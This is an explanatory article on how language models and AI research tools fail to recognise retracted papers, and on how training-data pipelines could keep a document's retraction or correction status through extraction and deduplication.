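| Not established, or not supported by research | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

The model called 12 of the claims true every time. It also accepted that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil of this species is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. It always expressed doubt about five claims, three of them about COVID-19. OpenAI may have trained the model to be careful with such subjects, or the training data may have contained a lot of text about them.

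It is hard to say how bad these figures are. A retracted claim can still be true if other studies support it, and most of the 61 were too specialised for the researchers to check. They also did not test the models on similar claims from sound papers, or on plausible invented ones. A model that agrees with most scientific-sounding statements would produce much the same table even if it had learned nothing from the retracted papers.

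Only three of the 61 retractions came after the training data ended. But the question did not mention a paper, so the model could have learned that a paper was retracted without connecting the retraction to the claim.

### Asking about the retraction itself

Thelwall's follow-up, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open models without web access on the 161 papers from the same collection that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave the models each paper's title and abstract and asked directly whether the paper had been retracted, why, and what the notice said.

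OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 retractions (18 per cent), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25, and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19. All three recognised the same 14 retractions and missed the same 125. If their answers had been unrelated, the expected number recognised by all three would have been less than one. The models had evidently learned about some retractions, and largely the same ones.

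Even the correct answers usually included wrong details. Gemma correctly identified a paper on superconductivity near room temperature as retracted, but gave fabricated data as the reason. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed the measurements, the data processing and the origin of the materials.

To count false alarms, Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Given only the title and abstract, the models wrongly called an article retracted 28 times and correctly called one sound 48,803 times. Given the full text, they raised 55 false alarms and gave 48,977 correct answers, but nearly as many other responses were missing or in the wrong format. Some false alarms included an invented retraction notice with a journal, page numbers and a list of plagiarised sources.

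Retracted papers are so rare that even a false-alarm rate of 0.06 per cent would produce more false alarms than correct detections. At the rate in peS2o, a collection of 32,000 papers would contain ten retracted ones. Models with these average scores would find one or two of them and wrongly flag about 18 other papers. The models would probably do worse in practice, because most retracted papers are less famous than the ones in the test.

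The low scores may understate what the models had learned. The prompt included the instruction to answer "from its title and abstract", and negative answers often included the explanation that the text provided did not indicate a retraction. The models seem to have answered no because the prompt contained no retraction notice, which Thelwall had deliberately left out. The test rules out late retractions and unmarked web copies as explanations for the low scores, but a differently worded prompt might have revealed more of what the models had learned.

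The models did much better when the prompt contained a marker. Three of the MDPI articles had "RETRACTED:" in front of their titles, and when given the full text of these articles, the models answered correctly in eight of nine cases. DeepSeek gave the one wrong answer, finding "no indication" of a retraction. Three articles is a very small sample, but the result agrees with Gracia's finding that models choose the corrected version of a law when its label is in the prompt.

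### Checking a list of references

In 2025, Konradin Metze and colleagues tested whether 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, could identify the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list included 50 retracted papers by the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than anyone else, and his 50 most cited unretracted papers. The remaining 32 were by other researchers named J. Boldt.

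On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18 per cent of Boldt's other papers, but only about 4.5 per cent of those by the namesakes. This suggests that the chatbots had learned there were problems with Boldt's work, but not exactly which papers were affected. A corpus with plenty of news about Boldt but few individual retraction notices could cause this, as could a web search that found only the news.

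Some of the false alarms may since have become correct. According to Retraction Watch's *Now, 240*, journals were still retracting Boldt's papers in 2026. One journal retracted a 2006 article because several of the key studies it cited had been retracted.

Three months after the first round, Metze's team questioned seven of the chatbots again. Some now gave vaguer answers, such as that a paper was "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. It doesn't help someone who wants a clean list, but it is arguably the right answer for an unretracted paper by Boldt.

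Most of Boldt's retractions are old, so training cutoffs probably explain few of the misses. The averages do not show which chatbots searched the web or what they found, so the test cannot separate gaps in training from failed searches.

### Chatbots and research tools compared

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. Three (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) are meant for research. The small sample consisted of the ten most cited retracted papers and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025.

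For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether it had been retracted, and finally why. They asked every question twice and removed the word "retracted" from the titles they entered. They counted a tool as handling a paper correctly only if all five answers were right, and they did not count vague words such as "controversial" as a warning.

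| Tool | Papers handled correctly, of 15 | Papers in overviews without a warning, of 15 | Ratings that changed on repetition, of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The research tools did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on their own databases, which may not receive new retractions promptly. If that explains the result, the tools' searches returned unmarked copies of retracted papers, but the researchers did not examine the databases and write that they cannot determine the cause.

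The overview scores are even harder to interpret, because a tool got credit for not mentioning the retracted paper whether it had excluded the paper, failed to find it or preferred a better one. Copilot's low figure of two may therefore be partly luck. When the researchers later repeated the overview questions for papers that had not been retracted, the tools found up to 90 per cent of them, but these were newer versions of the tools.

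The researchers report that the tools handled the five papers retracted in spring 2025 as badly as the famous cases. Models are unlikely to have learned about such recent retractions in training, so if timing were the main cause, the tools would probably have done better on the famous cases. The result counts a little against that explanation, but five papers are not much evidence.

### Retraction lists and newer chatbots

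A tool can also look up each paper in a database of retractions before it answers. The best evidence that this works is still the small test by MIT Technology Review, in which Consensus cited far fewer retracted papers once it had retraction data. The zero for Consensus in the table is consistent with this, because Labenbacher and colleagues list the version they used as July 2025 and the reporters saw the improvement in August.

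Consensus is also the clearest case where the cause is at least partly known. The lookup was evidently the problem for the retracted papers it stopped citing, regardless of what the underlying model had learned. It may have continued to cite a few others because the retraction data had gaps or because it failed to use the data.

Without such a lookup, even a good search engine may favour a retracted paper because it closely matches the question. Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking* that ordinary retrieval looks for relevant documents and takes no account of how well their claims have held up.

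All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's are far more capable. McIntosh and Agrawal's *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026) describes the newest check, in which they asked ChatGPT two questions. When they asked for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, it recommended a study by food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" and did not mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. When they asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a molecule on immune cells, regulates the immune response, it chose a 2015 paper that the journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data.

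These two examples show that the problem still occurs, but not how often. McIntosh and Agrawal do not name the version of ChatGPT or report whether it searched the web. The soy paper had been retracted nine years earlier, so the answer cannot be explained by a recent retraction. The model may not have learned of the retraction, may have failed to mention it, or may have found a copy that was not marked as retracted. The question asked for trustworthy research, which gave the model good reason to mention a retraction.

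### A disease that never existed

Retracted papers are hard to use as tests because nobody knows all the text about them that a model has processed. Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team therefore invented a disease, bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after exposure to blue light. Since no earlier text mentioned it, a chatbot that brought it up unprompted must have got it from the team's texts or from someone who had repeated them.

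The team published two blog posts and two preprints. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), states in its results section that "this entire paper is made up". It also calls the disease fictional in its conclusions and thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy.

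But the title and abstract contain none of this. The abstract states that bixonimania affects about one person in 90,000 and that a program can detect it with 92 per cent accuracy. The only hint that the condition is invented is the range given for blue light, 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red. A search tool that read only the abstract would have found what looked like a normal medical paper, with the usual note that nobody had reviewed it.

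| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint goes online |
| April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe the disease as real |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes a paper that cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
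| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. Some answers followed direct questions about bixonimania, while others followed questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

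These first answers are unlikely to have come from training, because developers normally need months to release a model trained on new web pages, and the first preprint had been online for five days at most. Live search is a much more plausible source, at least where the chatbot named the disease unprompted. When the question already contained the name, the chatbot might also have made up a description to fit it.

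The dates also limit what the answers show about whether the chatbots ignored the admission that the paper was made up. When the chatbots answered, the second preprint did not yet exist, and the blog posts had been online for weeks longer than the first. A chatbot that had found only a blog post, or only the preprint's abstract, would never have received the admission. Researchers would need a record of the text each chatbot retrieved to check whether this happened. In 2025, ChatGPT could still suggest bixonimania to people who described sore eyes and pink eyelids. By then the texts could also have entered its training data, so neither retrieval nor training can be ruled out as the source.

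Some human readers did no better. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes and published the results in the journal *Cureus* as *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. In a passage on screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024). They repeated the claim without the jokes, the admission or the note that the source was unreviewed. The sentence stayed in the peer-reviewed article for 16 months with no marker.

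The server took 23 months to put "Withdrawn:" in front of the second preprint's title and add a statement that the content was fabricated. Several chatbots began to give correct answers once the experiment became known, but the web now has many articles about the hoax. A chatbot that calls bixonimania fake today may have found one of them, so asking about the disease no longer tests whether a system would notice the admission in the preprint itself.

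## How a pipeline could keep status attached

A pipeline can keep a document's editorial status by storing it in a separate field, where cleaning the text cannot delete it. Gracia proposes such a field for every document, with a link to the corrigendum, erratum or retraction notice. Extended to banners, tags and duplicate copies, the procedure would have seven steps:

1. Save the raw page with the server's header, the address and the time of the download.
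2. Before cleaning the page, copy any banner, tag or title label into a status field.
3. Record a stable identifier, such as a paper's DOI (the permanent code that publishers register for it), and the revision.
4. When removing duplicates, combine the status fields of all the copies and have a person review any conflicts.
5. Look up the identifiers in outside lists of retractions and corrections.
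6. Repeat the lookup before each training run.
7. Drop each affected document, give it less weight or label it.

Different projects already carry out parts of this procedure. The fourth step, combining the status of several copies, is the least developed. Some projects keep the information needed for it, but their documentation does not describe carrying it out.

### Saving the page and its markers

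Web archives commonly store pages in the WARC format, which keeps the server's header along with the page's code. The crawls behind *RefinedGAW*, the German academic corpus, use it. A builder who keeps these files can search them for a banner that the extractor deleted.

Downloading the pages again later is an unreliable way to recover their status. In August 2026, the RefinedGAW team tried to fetch a sample of its web pages and PDFs from their original addresses. They estimated that 36 per cent of the web pages and 40 per cent of the PDFs were still available. The share was only 19 per cent for web pages from a February 2013 crawl. A page that is still online may also have gained or lost a banner since the crawl.

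Builders can't always share the pages they save. The RefinedGAW team publishes only an index of addresses and metadata, without the texts, because European law on redistributing such collections is unsettled. An index like this could include a status field. It already has 18 language-model annotations for each document, on matters such as quality, audience and commercial bias, but none on editorial status. The same model couldn't reliably add one, because it reads the extracted text, which may already have lost the banner.

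The pipeline therefore has to search for markers before extraction. This is easiest on the sites of publishers that follow NISO's guideline. NISO recommends the "RETRACTED:" label in the title and a header with the retraction date on the pages of the PDF. It also shows how to record the retraction in JATS, a format publishers use to exchange articles. The paper's entry gets a dated "retraction" event and a link to the notice, and a partial retraction gets a separate type of event.

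The guideline is voluntary and has gaps. Papers under an expression of concern generally keep their titles and get no watermark, so a program that checks only for changed titles and watermarks will miss them. The guideline doesn't cover errata or corrigenda. Some publishers have also given a retraction notice the same DOI as the retracted paper, so a program can't easily tell which of the two it has found.

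A program that searches for words such as "retracted" will make mistakes, so it should save each marker's exact wording and position, not just a yes or no. NISO warns that people and machines may treat a missing tag as a sign that there are no concerns. The status field therefore needs separate values for "no marker found" and "not checked".

### Wikipedia's maintenance templates

Wikimedia already supplies some of this information to companies that reuse its articles, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Data Dictionary*. For each revision, one field counts uses of four maintenance templates, three that mark a need for a citation, clarification or an update, and one that marks the article as not neutral. Another field shows whether the article has a noindex tag, which on a new article usually means nobody has reviewed it. On Wikipedias whose volunteers approve revisions, a third field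 shows whether they have approved the revision.

The four counts do not include {{Disputed}}, the notice that an article's facts may be wrong, but a builder can find it in the full feed, which also lists every template an article uses. The developers' task for the feature on Wikimedia Phabricator started with the same four templates and had "Consider all dispute templates" as a later item. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, the counts covered only the English Wikipedia when they were introduced.

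The feed leaves out values that are zero or false, so if an article has no count of neutrality warnings, it may have no such warnings, or Wikimedia may not count them in that language. A builder has to know which languages the counts cover before recording "no marker found".

The free dataset that Wikimedia Enterprise updated in May 2026 has less. It includes a revision number for each of its 10.5 million English and French Wikipedia articles, but no list of templates. The dataset's card, *structured wikipedia* (Wikimedia Enterprise, 2026), lists "credibility signals", many of them in the part of the record where the data dictionary puts the template counts. But neither the card nor the Wikimedia Enterprise announcement mentions the counts. A builder who wants to rely on the counts should first look for them in some articles that are known to have a warning.

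The dataset's plain text also omits superscripts, including Wikipedia's "citation needed" tags, so it keeps doubtful claims without the tags.

The dataset does include scores from machine-learning models. One estimates how likely editors are to revert the revision, and another gives the share of sentences that need a citation and lack one. These are predictions about the text, whereas a maintenance template records what an editor decided. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that the signals do not rank edits or assess whether content is accurate. A pipeline should store the scores apart from the status field so nobody later mistakes a high revert risk for a dispute.

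Other datasets keep more of the tags. *MegaWika 2* (Barham, May and Van Durme, 2025) describes a collection of 77 million Wikipedia articles in 50 languages that records the exact position of each "citation needed" tag in its sentence. Penedo's FineWiki stores the wikitext, where a program can usually find both the tags and the warning boxes.

| Dataset | Revision | Warning boxes | "Citation needed" tags |
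|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia's full feed | Number | In the list of templates | Counted |
| Wikimedia's free dataset | Number | No list of templates | Missing from the text; counts uncertain |
| FineWiki | Number | In the wikitext, where available | In the wikitext, where available |
| MegaWika 2 | Date | In the wikitext | Kept with their positions |

A tag records what one editor thought on a particular day, and other editors may disagree or have since fixed the problem. The revision number lets a builder check whether the current article still has the tag. If the tag is gone, the builder should replace the stored text as well as the status. Deleting only the tag could leave the faulty sentence in the corpus without a warning.

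### Identifiers that survive copying

The best identifier depends on the kind of document. Papers have DOIs, arXiv preprints have an identifier with a version number, and internet standards have RFC numbers. EU laws have CELEX numbers, but their records also need to include the language, because a corrigendum may correct only one language version. For example, the error in the French version of Directive 2002/15/EC is no reason to flag the English text.

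Many pages have no such identifier. RefinedGAW identifies each document by a hash of its extracted text, which works well for finding identical copies in the same collection, but less well when someone extracts the text again. In the team's download test, many PDFs were identical to the archived files, but only 36 per cent of these identical files produced the stored text again, because the software that reads the scanned pages does not always give the same result. A builder should therefore also save a hash of the original file.

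RefinedGAW records addresses, dates and links between versions, so a document's history also survives deduplication. If a journal's page gained a banner between two crawls and the extractor kept the banner, the index would contain both versions and a link between them. The index links only texts from the same address, so it would not connect the journal's page with a slightly different copy on a mirror site.

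### One paper in five copies

Suppose a journal publishes a trial in 2021 that finds a drug halves the risk of stroke, then retracts the paper in March 2024 because of an error in the analysis. A corpus builder's crawls contain five copies of the paper, and MinHash groups all five together.

| Copy | Downloaded | DOI on the page | Status marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: journal's page | May 2022 | Yes | None yet |
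| B: journal's page | June 2025 | Yes | "RETRACTED:" and a banner |
| C: university repository | September 2025 | Yes | None |
| D: mirror | February 2026 | No | None |
| E: author's website, with the analysis corrected | November 2025 | No | None |

Keeping the newest copy, D, would lose the marker, and a random choice would probably lose it too. If the pipeline first collects the status fields of all five copies, the marker on B applies to the whole group, whichever copy the software keeps.

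The flag should start a review, not decide the outcome. Suppose the search for markers wrongly finds one on 1 per cent of sound pages, independently for each page. The chance of at least one false alarm in a group of n copies is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 5 per cent for five copies and 63 per cent for 100. If one marked copy automatically condemned all the others, the most widely copied articles would be the most likely to be flagged by mistake.

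A program can determine the status of most of this group without human review. A, B and C have the same DOI, so the journal's retraction applies to all three. D has no DOI, but it differs from A only in the footer, so the program can mark D as retracted too and note that it based this on matching text.

E is the difficult case because most of its wording matches the other copies, but the author has corrected the error and the page now reports that the drug has no clear effect. The program has to look at the passages that differ, because a similarity score would barely reflect a change in a few numbers. A reviewer would take E out of the group and record it as an unreviewed revision by the author. Without this step, the pipeline would either mark the corrected version as retracted or delete it as a duplicate of the faulty one.

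In groups formed by chains of matches, status should pass only between copies that match each other directly.

If the pipeline keeps D as the newest copy, its record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Text and file identifiers | Hashes of the extracted text and the original page |
| Work identifier | The paper's DOI, taken from copy A because the texts match |
| Source and date | The mirror's address, February 2026 |
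| Raw copy | Location of the page in the crawl archive |
| Marker on this copy | None found |
| Markers on other copies | "RETRACTED:" and the banner's wording, copy B, June 2025 |
| Status | Retracted in March 2024, whole paper |
| Reason | Error in the analysis |
| Evidence | Publisher's notice and an entry in an outside list |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026 |
| Related version | Copy E, corrected by the author |
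| Action | Leave out of training, keep the retraction notice |

The "marker on this copy" field is useful even when the paper's status is known, because it shows a later user that the retraction label came from somewhere else. If the match with A turns out to be wrong, the user can undo it.

This merging works only if the software compares the copies. If a pipeline deduplicates a corpus in separate parts, D, which has no DOI, could be the only copy in its part. The builder could then compare its title with a list of retracted papers. Gracia searched peS2o in much this way, and flagging every match automatically would have produced about 420 wrong flags. According to Gracia, the wrong matches are to another publication of the same work, so a reviewer might decide to flag some of them anyway.

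### Lists of retractions and corrections

The most useful list for research papers comes from Crossref, where publishers register DOIs. In 2023 it acquired the Retraction Watch database and made it public. *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023), from EASE, an association of science editors, reports that Crossref had about 14,000 retractions, Retraction Watch had 43,000, and the two combined had around 50,000. Only about 7,000 were in both, so a builder who used either list alone would have missed thousands.

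Crossref now provides retractions from both publishers and Retraction Watch. Crossref's *Retraction Watch* explains that a program can request them through Crossref's public interface, and that each entry shows which source it came from. The full Retraction Watch list is also available as a file, which Crossref updates every working day. In its announcement of the combined data, Crossref notes that the same retraction may appear more than once, from different sources, so a builder should count DOIs rather than entries. Each Retraction Watch entry has a record number that can be used to look up the reasons for the retraction in the file.

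A tool that checks only one source can miss a retraction that is already public. In *Retracted articles* (2026), a discussion on the forum of the reference manager Zotero, a user described a paper that its publisher had marked as retracted in Crossref on 1 December 2025. Zotero still did not show the retraction about four months later, and the user suspected that it checked only the Retraction Watch list. This is one user's report, but the two lists have differed before. OpenAlex is another possible check, although it missed 5 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's citation sample.

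Programs can also retrieve corrections to laws and standards. According to Gracia, EUR-Lex links EU acts to their corrigenda and consolidated versions, and the RFC Editor publishes its errata in machine-readable form. A pipeline should use only the errata marked "Verified" and store the dates they were reported and verified, because the last update can come years later.

A corrigendum gives the right wording, so the builder can use it to repair the text. In the French directive, a program would replace the phrase about one year with the phrase about two years in the article named in the corrigendum. It should do this only if it finds the exact wording, and it should note the change in the record. The raw copy keeps the original wording for anyone who needs the law as first published.

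The results of all these lookups go out of date. If a builder checks a corpus three months before training starts, then at the 2023 rate journals will retract roughly 2,500 more papers in between. If the corpus contains a third of them, the share Gracia's search found in peS2o, it will include about 800 newly retracted papers. Repeating the lookup takes little computation compared with training, because it needs only the papers' identifiers.

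Wikipedia changes much faster, but a builder doesn't have to process all of it again. Barham and colleagues designed their software to process only the articles that have changed since the previous Wikipedia download. Wikimedia Enterprise also offers a feed of every edit as it happens, though it considers a dated snapshot good enough for most pretraining. That is reasonable for most of the text, but articles with a dispute tag are few enough to check again just before training.

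### Dropping, down-weighting or labelling

How a pipeline should treat a flagged document depends on the reason for the flag. If a journal retracted a paper because its results were unreliable, leaving the paper out is a sensible default. If the reason was plagiarism, the results may be sound, and the plagiarised original may already be in the corpus. A pipeline shouldn't delete an article just because an editor tagged it as needing citations.

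The reason is not always available. NISO recommends that publishers state it in the notice's metadata but does not require this, because the law may prevent a publisher from disclosing, for example, a finding of misconduct. Where the reason is missing, the record should leave it unspecified, because a builder who guesses "error" or "fraud" would add a claim that the journal never made.

Dropping a retracted paper can also remove evidence of its retraction. Suppose the builder deletes all copies of the stroke trial and a length filter removes the short retraction notice. Later papers that cite the trial stay in the corpus, so a model can still learn the finding from them but is less likely to learn about the retraction. The builder should exempt retraction notices from length filters and from rules that delete repeated passages.

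Many notices do not mention the finding at all. A builder could replace the paper with a short text that does:

> In March 2024, the journal retracted this trial because of an error in the analysis. The trial does not show that the drug halves the risk of stroke.

A pipeline could replace a retracted paper with a notice that states the paper's claim and says the paper was retracted. This would connect the retraction to the claim a user is likely to ask about. But it would also repeat the claim, and experiments on false statements suggest that a model may learn a claim even from text that rejects it. Builders would have to test such notices before using them to replace thousands of papers.

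Down-weighting multiplies a document's contribution to the training loss by a number w between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, nine copies of a law contained an error and one contained the correction. If a builder gives each faulty copy the weight w, the best prediction gives the error a probability of

9w / (9w + 1).

With w = 0.5 this is still 0.82, but it falls to 0.47 with w = 0.1 and to 0.08 with w = 0.01. A modest reduction in weight therefore does little against an error with many copies, and a large reduction is almost the same as dropping the copies. Down-weighting is better suited to uncertain cases, such as an article whose neutrality editors dispute, because the model can still learn from the rest of the text.

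Labelling keeps everything, but a single warning at the top of a document may have little effect on what a model learns. Even if the builder leaves the label out of the text, the status field lets them train one model with labels and another without, or search for affected papers years later. The builder can change any of the three choices later as long as the raw copy and the record remain.

### Records about whole datasets

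Most documentation of training data describes whole datasets rather than individual documents. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training datasets, traces each dataset's source, creators and licence. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the official template, this summary includes the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, among other things.

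Neither kind of record shows the status of an individual paper. A developer could correctly list peS2o in a summary, and readers couldn't tell from the entry that the dataset contains thousands of retracted papers. A journal's web address doesn't help either, because the site has both sound and retracted papers.

Dataset-level records help trace a problem once someone has found it. If a researcher finds an uncorrected law in EurlexResources, a list of the models trained on that dataset shows which ones to test. The list has to name the exact version each model was trained on, since a later version may have fixed the error. With a status file for individual documents as well, the researcher could trace a problem from the model to the dataset and then to the affected text.

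A file listing each text's editorial status could be separate from the dataset. Its maintainer could then publish a new version each month without re-releasing billions of unchanged words, and dataset builders who aren't allowed to redistribute the texts could still share the file. Users would match its entries to their own copies of the texts by DOI, revision number or hash.

### When the status changes after training

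Updating a record changes only the corpus. A model that has already trained on the paper stays the same, because it doesn't store documents in separate places from which someone could delete one. In a simple form of training, each step changes the model's internal numbers, θ, according to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ(θₜ),

where η sets the size of the step and gₜ is the gradient, which shows how the loss on the current batch of text changes with each number. If the stroke trial is in the batch at step 1,000, it changes θ, and the gradient at every later step depends on the changed numbers. Subtracting the trial's own step at the end would therefore not produce the model that would have resulted without it.

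To remove a retracted paper's influence from a trained model exactly, the developer has to return to a version saved before the paper first appeared and repeat the rest of the training without it. If the training data contains five copies at random positions, the first appears a sixth of the way through on average, so the developer would have to repeat the other five sixths. With thousands of newly retracted papers, the first would appear almost immediately, and the developer would have to start again. Doing this for every retraction is far too expensive for a large model, so the practical time to remove such papers is before training the next model.

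Unlearning is an alternative that takes less compute. The developer trains the existing model a little further to weaken particular knowledge, for instance by lowering the probability of the false claim. The developer could also train the model on documents that report the retraction. Either method could affect related knowledge, such as the results of sound trials of the same drug. The repair is also hard to confirm, because a model's direct answers can recover while its decisions do not, as in Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game. The developer would therefore have to test both whether the model repeats the finding and whether it still recommends the drug.

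Without changing the model, a system can look up a paper's DOI in Crossref's data before a chatbot cites it. If the paper has been retracted, the system either leaves it out or notes the retraction in the prompt. This check can reflect a retraction within days, and it is the only one of these remedies fast enough for routine use. Gracia's test suggests that larger models make good use of a clear label in the prompt.

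Looking up a paper's status works only when the system knows which paper to check. If the model answers from memory that the drug halves the risk of stroke, the answer contains no DOI. The system would first have to search for the source of the claim, and the search might return the unmarked mirror, copy D. The status record from the corpus would also help in this case, because it connects the mirror's text to the journal's DOI and so to the retraction.
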